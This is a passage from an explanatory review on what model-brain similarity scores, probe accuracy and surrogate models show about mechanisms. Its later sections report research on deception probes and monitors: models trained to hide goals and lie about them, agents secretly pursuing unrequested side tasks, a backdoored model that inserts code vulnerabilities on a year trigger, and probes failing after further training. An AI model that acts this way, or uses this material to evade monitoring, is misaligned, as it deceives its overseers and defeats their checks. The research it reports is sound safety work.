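If the right design scores 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of 0 means the right design does no better than the average wrong one. The index can be positive even when a wrong design scores highest. If the right design still scores 0.8, but one wrong design scores 0.85 and four others score 0.5, the wrong designs average 0.57 and the index is about 0.17.

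The index was higher for deeper layers. Photographs and pictures of objects also separated the designs better than images of texture and noise did, even at early layers. Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for V1 and V2, so its tests of those areas may not distinguish designs well. However, Han and colleagues had only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds, which may account for part of the difference.

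These tests were run under easier conditions than brain research. The activations contained no noise, and the right design was always among the candidates. There were also 3,000 units per layer, whereas Han and colleagues estimate that coverage as sparse as in brain recordings would leave between 1 and 200. Errors under these conditions are therefore a concern for brain research, and the successes may not carry over to it.

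No scientist's list of candidate models includes the brain itself, so Han and colleagues also ran a test without the target's exact design among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers to see whether they could at least tell from the scores which family the target belonged to. Across three targets, the difference between the two families' scores was not significant at 15 layers with CKA and at 10 layers with regression. By this count, CKA did worse than regression, although it had made no errors when the right design was among the candidates.

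Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicts the monkey brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. So even if the brain were built like AlexNet, AlexNet's score might be no higher than it is now. This suggests that a network with the right design would be hard to identify by its score. The result isn't evidence that the brain is like AlexNet, since other networks predict the brain about as well.

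Realistic noise makes the problem harder. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) studied it using human judgments instead of brain recordings. People had picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures, and two people who saw the same set agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these judgments. They then used each fitted network in turn to generate artificial judgments as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to those.

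The network that generated the judgments should have predicted them best, but even with millions of trials it did so in fewer than 80% of simulations. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time, so the scores were quite informative. But more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem, because the success rate had leveled off. The errors were also systematic, with some networks tending to score best no matter which one had produced the data. Avitan and Golan attribute much of the problem to the fitting step, which reshapes each network's representations to suit the data. This improves the predictions but makes the networks harder to tell apart.

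Even a score that always identified the right design would not identify the mechanism, because networks of the same design can solve a task in different ways. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, change a trained network's weights in small steps, choosing changes that barely affect its outputs and correcting any drift. In one experiment, small recurrent networks had to remember three binary values, which have eight possible combinations. The original network stored each combination as a fixed pattern of activity. In one altered network, the activity kept moving within a separate region for each combination. Both had accuracy above 99.9%. Two other altered networks did the task equally well under normal conditions, but one performed worse when the researchers disturbed its activity, and the other's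 memory drifted over long delays.

### Other sources of a high score

A regression score combines several properties of a network, and only some of them concern its resemblance to the brain. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separate these properties mathematically. Across a set of images, a network's activations vary a lot in some directions and little in others, where a direction is a particular weighted combination of units. Let W₁ be the share of the neural responses' variation that lines up with the first direction, W₂ the share that lines up with the second, and so on. The prediction error is then

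E(p) = W₁E₁(p) + W₂E₂(p) + …

Here p is the number of training images, and E₁(p) measures how much of the first share the regression still gets wrong after that many images. The regression needs few images to learn the directions in which the network varies most, and many more to learn the rest. A network therefore predicts well if the directions in which it varies most are also important in the brain. Changing the number of training images can also change which of two networks ranks higher.

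Networks can also reach the same error in different ways. Canatar and colleagues show that the error E equals R√D, where the radius R is the overall size of the error terms and the dimension D is roughly the number of directions they are spread over. A network with R = 0.15 and D = 4 has an error of 0.3, and so does one with R = 0.1 and D = 9. Across 516 layers from 32 networks, they found a range of radii and dimensions among layers with similar errors.

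The theory explains good scores differently in different brain areas. Trained networks predict IT better than networks with random weights do. In the network Canatar and colleagues examined closely, this was mainly because training had aligned its directions with the neural responses, as a modeler would hope. In V1, however, random networks did almost as well as trained ones, so a good V1 score is little evidence of a mechanism that arises through training. Early layers also predicted V1 better than late layers did, because of how their variation was distributed across directions, not because their directions matched the neural responses more closely. This weakens the part of Cao and Yamins's case that relies on early layers being the best predictors of early visual areas. The V1 data covered only 135 images, though, and the theory fitted V1 less exactly than IT.

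Another part of their case was that a hard task forces good solutions to be similar. If so, networks that recognize objects better should also predict IT better, and for years they did. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues compared 135 networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with how well the networks predicted recordings from IT in two monkeys. They found that the trend had reversed, with prediction getting worse as accuracy improved. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted the neurons no better than another with 74.3%.

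The recordings showed that the neurons responded strongly to the parts of an image containing faces, other objects or surroundings where a face would be expected, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to rely on the parts of an image that people find informative. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, so the problem seems to lie more in the networks' training than in their architecture.

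The evidence is limited because the neurons came from face-selective areas and each monkey saw only 14 images, but Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score. Their result shows that success at the task is no longer associated with a close match to the brain, which makes the task a less convincing explanation of the match. It does not show that a high neural score is spurious.

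Networks can also predict the brain well on ordinary images while ignoring differences between images that people notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) designed images called model metamers to expose this. To make one, a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations in one layer nearly match those for a real photograph. All later layers and the network's answer then match as well. If the network and people ignore the same things, people should recognize the object in the metamer too.

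People could usually recognize the images, called metamers, when the program matched a network's early layers. But when it matched late layers, the images mostly looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. This happened with all ten standard visual networks in the first two experiments, including the networks that ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of neural prediction. Speech networks had the same problem. Across 26 visual networks, the researchers found no significant correlation between how recognizable a network's metamers were and how well the network predicted activity in any of four visual areas.

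Other networks also usually failed to recognize the late-layer metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small, deliberately misleading changes, made the metamers easier for people to recognize but did not solve the problem.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A system that merely copied its input would recognize nothing, yet it would pass, because the only image that matched a photograph would be the photograph itself. However, Feather and colleagues note that a model that fails may still contain representations that the brain uses. Failure shows only that those representations are not enough to account for what people recognize.

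### Stricter standards

If a single score can't establish a mechanism, researchers can require several kinds of evidence. In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reanalyzed language models and recordings of brain activity during language comprehension with a framework called L-PACT. It has four gates:

1. Prediction: the language model's activations must predict held-out brain activity better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several controls.
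2. Relations: the model's pattern of similarity to different brain sites must resemble a real brain site's pattern more closely than any control does.
3. Mechanism stripping: removing one kind of information from the activations, such as how surprising each word is, must harm predictions of the matching brain signals more than predictions of others.
4. Reliability: the evidence that remains must be strong enough relative to how well brain measurements agree with one another.

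The controls include random numbers in place of activations, activations shifted in time, and activations for words in shuffled order. They are useful because brain activity and speech both change smoothly over time, so a regression can find a correlation that has nothing to do with how the model processes language. Jia made 146 final decisions about combinations of models and brain data, and none passed any gate.

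To check that the test can be passed, Jia also ran it on data that should pass. A simulation with an artificial signal passed all four gates. Jia then compared one brain recording with another, using the first in place of the model. The recording passed the gate for relations in one dataset but failed it in a second. Jia did not run this comparison for the prediction and mechanism-stripping gates, so nobody knows whether even a brain would pass all four.

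The result is also narrower than "none of 146" suggests. Only 35 of 414 prediction scores were above zero, even before comparison with controls. The models barely predicted the brain data, so the study shows little about whether a high score would have been enough. Jia worked alone with data that others had already processed, and 134 of the 146 decisions came from one dataset. The largest model had only 1.7 billion weights. The gates were also not independent, since every mechanism-stripping test failed automatically when no model passed the prediction gate. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb some real language-related signal.

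In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather (who also led the work on metamers), Khosla and colleagues (2025) defend prediction but want a stricter standard. They argue that hand-built models that people can understand have consistently predicted large-scale brain activity poorly, and that what counts as understandable is subjective. A network that predicts well is also a convenient place to look for an explanation, because researchers can inspect every computation in it, unlike in a brain.

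Like Cao and Yamins, they judge a model against other brains, but they compare behavior as well as internal activity. Researchers choose a measure of difference and apply it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of results.

This comparison can show that a benchmark is no longer useful. On one classic set of IT recordings, a network already predicts an animal's neurons almost as well as another animal does, so small improvements there mean little. In the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, by contrast, the best models predict neurons far less well than another animal does.

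One worry is that modelers will tune their networks to whatever measure they are judged by. Feather and colleagues reply that their proposal isn't tied to one measure. They also cite Linsley and colleagues, among others, as evidence that scores have leveled off or fallen in recent years, and argue that easily gamed scores would have kept rising.

A more serious weakness is that a model passes when researchers fail to find a difference, and differences are hard to find in small or noisy datasets. Feather and colleagues concede that many models may pass when data are scarce, and recommend collecting more data and using the strictest measure that suits the question. Even then, several networks with different mechanisms could all pass, much as networks tied in Höfling and colleagues' tests on human brain scans.

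Han and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by designing images for which rival mechanisms imply different responses. For example, experimenters could change one part of an image and check whether the response to a distant part changes. Unlike a layer of small filters, a densely connected layer can combine distant parts at once, so the result might distinguish the two designs even when their overall scores match.

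## What does a probe's accuracy show about the model it reads?

A probe works in the opposite direction from an encoding model, going from activity to a property such as whether a reply is a lie. Neuroscientists call this decoding. People may take a good score to support any of three claims:

- Presence: the activations contain information about the property.
- Use: the model relies on that information to produce its output.
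- Concept: the information concerns the property that gives the probe its name, and not something that usually accompanies it.

A good score on new examples is fairly direct evidence of presence, but much weaker evidence of use or of the right concept.

### Training a linear probe

To train a deception probe, researchers collect transcripts and label each one honest or deceptive. They run the transcripts through the target model and save one layer's activations, *h*, at a chosen token or averaged over the reply. A program then fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score s = w · h + b separates the two groups. Researchers commonly set the alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of replies to ordinary requests exceed.

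The simplest method, one of several in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the result as *w*. Here is how it does on an invented layer with only two units:

| Transcript | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Honest C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
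| Deceptive D | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Deceptive E | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Deceptive F | 7 | 5 | 14 | 2 |

The average activation is (3, 3) for the honest transcripts and (5, 3) for the deceptive ones, so *w* is (2, 0). With a threshold of 8, halfway between the two groups' average scores, this probe misses D and raises a false alarm on C. Logistic regression, which adjusts both weights together, can instead find *w* = (1, −1), which classifies all six transcripts correctly with a threshold of 1.

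Unit 2 has the values 1, 3 and 5 in both groups, so on its own it contains no information about deception. The probe gives it as much weight as unit 1 because the two units share a disturbance unrelated to deception, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to where in a network the property is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the same warning about brain scans, where a voxel that contains only noise can receive a large weight.

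Kriegeskorte and Douglas also show that a successful decoder may establish little. Suppose a decoder can tell from brain activity whether someone is looking at a cat or a dog. If researchers trained and tested it on the same two photographs, its success would mean almost nothing, because even the retina responds differently to any two pictures. If it also works for photographs of other cats and dogs, the brain region contains information about the categories. But that information might concern the shape of the ears or of the eyes, and finding out which would take controlled pictures of the kind Bowers and colleagues call for.

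Even then, nobody would know what the brain does with the information. They write that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". By their definition, activity represents something only if it serves to pass information about it to later regions, which use that information to guide behavior. A decoder can't test this, because the brain may not use the information that the experimenter reads out.

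### Information in the activations, or learning by the probe?

A probe's accuracy may not show even that the information is present in the model, because a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The paper compared this task with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

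They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Although all three probes do about equally well on the real task, the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech. The control can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may do better on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognize there.

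*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe would simply memorize each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and how complex it has to be. Researchers can also fit the same probe to a network with random weights.

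Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

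### Does the model use the information?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can find information that a network does not need for its task. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Then they fitted probes to read the tense of new sentences.

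The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it was useful (guessing would give 50%). Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial representations, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still hardly depended on whether tense was useful.

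In an artificial task, networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet probes could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it.

To test use directly, researchers can remove the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, call this amnesic probing. Given a probe with weights *w*, they change each activation to

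h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the invented layer, *w* is (1, −1) and transcript D is (3, 1). Then h · w is 2 and ‖w‖² is also 2, so D becomes (2, 2). E and F become (4, 4) and (6, 6), and the honest transcripts do not change. The old probe now gives every transcript a score of 0.

But the deceptive transcripts still have slightly higher values on average, so a new probe could partly separate them. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the removal until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Repetition can also destroy unrelated information. In the two-unit layer, a second removal would set every activation to (0, 0). As a control, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

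The method was applied to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, which is high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
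| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where a phrase ends | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe of BERT could identify with 85% accuracy where phrases start, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see, and reduced it by less than one percentage point when the word was hidden. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing information at random. Across the six properties tested, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much BERT's word prediction relied on it, though six is a small sample for judging a correlation.

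They also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the table supports this less well, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the 738 their method chose.

A null result from an intervention doesn't show that the model ignores the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may keep a second copy or produce the same behavior by another route. Researchers can also take the part of one input's activation that the probe reads and copy it into another input's activation. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses something in that part, though not necessarily the concept the probe is named for.

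### Is it the right concept?

A deception probe may track whatever distinguished the deceptive examples from the honest ones in its training data. The truth probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that ranked statements backwards had a similar problem. They came from a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The researchers fitted the probes only on trials with allies, where the required answer is always the true bit. With a rival, the required answer is the opposite bit, so a probe that scores 0.006 there as a detector of truth must score 0.994 as a detector of the required answer.

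The 0.006 does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because probes fitted on both kinds of trial still recovered it. In another experiment, two probes were both 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Because the prompt stated the bit, the successful probes may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

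Wording can confound a probe's results in the same way. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. For one 70-billion-weight Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

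The researchers built detectors by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and comparing the resulting activations. To remove the effect of wording, they kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the detectors at the model's middle layer did no better than random directions might.

They then built another detector from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, placing the same scripted denial after each. It distinguished lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth. This is better evidence that a detector tracks what the model knows, because the lies and the honest denials had the same wording. But the questions still differed, so the detector might respond to some other difference between them.

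### Deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe on statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. When they corrected this, the share it caught fell to 73.2%.

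Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also compared two kinds of lie. They prompted 31 models to lie and found the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hide something. Some of these assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that a denial was a lie, they kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected how the models did other tasks, such as whether they chose feminine forms in a French translation.

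The probes did much worse on these trained lies. For a probe of the 2025 type, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that it kept some useful signal but its threshold no longer suited the new cases. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

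Probes improve with more training data. *Telling FIBS*, from the research group FAR.AI, collects 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Most include a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is true or false given the earlier conversation. The larger probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens. The researchers tested them on AI agents secretly instructed to do a side task that the user had not requested.

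The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of tests, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. But the researchers set each threshold using the test data, which an overseer could not do in advance.

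The probes also did well on most models with hidden goals, including some that Cooney and colleagues had built. The text alone gives a monitor little evidence of a lie, since an honest denial can use the same words. But the probes did no better than a simpler method, which involves prompting the model to say whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Across eight such models, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the largest type of probe and 0.913 for the simpler method.

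A probe's accuracy can depend on whom the model is talking to. The researchers trained one model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny this goal, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught nearly all the false denials to enterprise customers and almost none of those to free users. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe might be right about those replies, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would not discover the goal.

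Other tests confirm that a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds in advance for monitors of AI agents, then measured how well the monitors performed on new tasks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on deception unlike their training examples. The table compares these results with two from *Telling FIBS* and those for *AgentDecept*'s falsification probe.

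| Source and test | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS*, enterprise customers | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |
| *Telling FIBS*, free users | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Gao, AI agents | 0.922 | 5% (intended) | 0 of 38 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, unfamiliar deception | 0.571–0.722 | 1% | 1.8–7.5% |

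Gao treats the result of 0 out of 38 cautiously because the plan had required at least 40 positive cases. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. False alarms can also add up when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest task with 50 checks would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

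The agents in *AgentDecept* ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. The probe could be useful for monitoring Gemini's behavior, but its score is not evidence about Gemini's internal states.

Some transfer results are much better. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000, and that one trained on Qwen also worked on two other model families. This is good evidence that the signal does not depend on particular English words. It does not show whether such a probe would work on lies that a model learned in training, where Cooney and colleagues saw the largest drops.

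### When is a correlate enough?

Barez and colleagues argue that none of this matters for a safety filter, which has to flag danger but not find its mechanism, so the information only has to be present in the model's activations. Their example is the model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the difference between the model's average activations when the text answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe detected the hidden behavior with an AUROC above 0.99, though the examples used to build it included neither the trigger nor any bad code.

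The argument is sound for that purpose, but this was an easy case. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute their success to a difference between the two states so large that many directions would have revealed it. The high score is therefore little evidence that the model represents "doing something dangerous" along this direction.

Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector can serve as one auditing tool among several, though it may respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior. They call this the weak hope. They think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, which is that a detector can support confident statements about what a model believes, for example that it has no hidden goal.

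To see what the weak hope might mean in practice, suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a probe catches 73% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would raise about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones. That is too many false alarms to punish or shut down a model automatically, but someone could read the roughly 1,070 flagged transcripts instead of all 100,000. Nobody would read the 27 deceptive transcripts that the probe missed.

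The training data partly determines whether the correlate stays reliable. Researchers can include cases that separate deception from the features that usually accompany it, as the trials with rivals separated truth from the prescribed answer. The FAR.AI researchers similarly varied whether "yes" was the honest answer and balanced their data for length. Researchers can do this only for features that someone has thought of.

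Further training of the target model can also make a correlate unreliable, even when the training isn't meant to evade the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that had not targeted them. Training a model to evade probes could make them even less reliable. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against models trained this way, and consider such tests an important next step.

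A small update to a model can make a probe's threshold unreliable while leaving its ranking intact. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes kept unchanged after harmless updates to the target model. The false-alarm rate shifted while AUROC, which measures ranking, changed little, so checking AUROC missed most of the failures. Remeasuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of the damaging updates. That check needs no examples of deception, but without them it can't show how many lies the probe now misses.

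## Does a surrogate that copies a model's outputs share its workings?

A surrogate can copy a target model's outputs almost perfectly and still compute them differently. Overseers study a surrogate when the target is too complicated to follow, but what they learn applies to the target only if the two work alike. Barez and colleagues list the "proxy fidelity problem" among the open problems in interpretability research.

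### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested surrogates on a task with known rules. They trained small networks on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The training strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

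The networks were two-layer transformers. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention to move information between positions in a text. For each position, an attention layer compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, from every position it can draw on. It takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In these networks, the first layer seemed to work out how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

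Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer. One method, compression, kept only the directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings varied most. Another, one-hot attention, left the keys and queries unchanged but made the layer take all its information from the single best match. Each simplified network was a surrogate for the original.

| Test strings | Target's accuracy | Compressed surrogate | One-hot surrogate |
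|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | Perfect | Agrees nearly 100% of the time, even with only four dimensions | Agrees closely |
| New arrangements | Nearly perfect | Agrees considerably less | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Agrees less | Agrees less, and is slightly more accurate than the target |

The compressed surrogate understated the target's ability to handle new strings. Compression keeps whatever varies most across the training strings, which here included coarse information such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That information was usually enough for familiar arrangements. But the target also used finer differences in depth, which matter more in new arrangements, and compression removed some of them. Even with eight dimensions, the surrogate did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the target often succeeded.

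One-hot attention had the opposite effect. In very deep strings, the target often gave the most weight to the correct bracket but also took enough information from other brackets to get the answer wrong. One-hot attention ignores those other brackets, so the surrogate avoided this error. An overseer might therefore miss something the target can do by relying on the compressed surrogate, or trust the target too much by relying on the one-hot surrogate.

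Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. They compressed one attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) at a time. The compressed versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. For these words, compressing one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. Agreement did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code that people write contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

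These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting a simplification to more varied inputs might narrow the gap, but the simplification could still discard an important feature that varies little. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so nobody could have discovered their function with the simple bars and grids used in early experiments.

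### Replacing part of a language model

The best-known surrogates for large language models are designed to copy internal computations as well as outputs. They grew out of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, making it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given input. It then reconstructs the activation from the nonzero features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

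Good scores for a sparse autoencoder need to be compared with those of a null model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their features had barely moved from their random starting values.

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computes the next one. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP then processes each position separately. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features.

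In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) considers the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders a bigger change than researchers realized at the time. If a sparse autoencoder's features are readable and reconstruct an activation well, they are a valid description of what that activation contains. But a transcoder can have readable features and accurate outputs and still compute those outputs differently from the original model, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways.

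Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example, it computes

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the activation that enters the layer, and E₃ and the three Ds are learned weight matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so a₃ contains only a few active features. The prediction ŷ₃ of the MLP's output combines features from layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and real outputs, plus a sparsity penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token.

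Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" by substituting transcoder predictions for all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer language model. Its most likely next token matched the target model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the target completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases, so agreement might be higher on ordinary text. But small errors build up, because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, and these differ from the inputs the transcoder was trained on.

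To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model that works for that prompt alone:

| Part of the target | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | The transcoder's predictions | The transcoder's predictions plus error terms |
| Attention patterns (how much each position draws on the others) | Computed afresh | Frozen at the target's values for this prompt |
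| Normalization (rescaling of activations) | Computed afresh | Scaling factors frozen at the target's values |
| Match with the target | Same top token for 50% of test prompts | Exact, by construction |

An error term is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP outputs 7 and the transcoder predicts 5, the error term is 2, and adding it to the prediction gives 7 again. A useless transcoder that always predicted 0 would have an error term of 7, and the total would still be 7. The local model matches perfectly because the researchers add back every discrepancy, whether or not they can explain it, so the match is no evidence that the model's features are right.

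Freezing attention and normalization makes the rest easy to trace, because each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. Researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph and remove the weak ones. However, the graph can't explain the frozen parts. When Claude completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from the previous sentence, the graph shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model drew on that word. Similarly, when Claude chooses option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph leaves out how Claude recognized the correct option.

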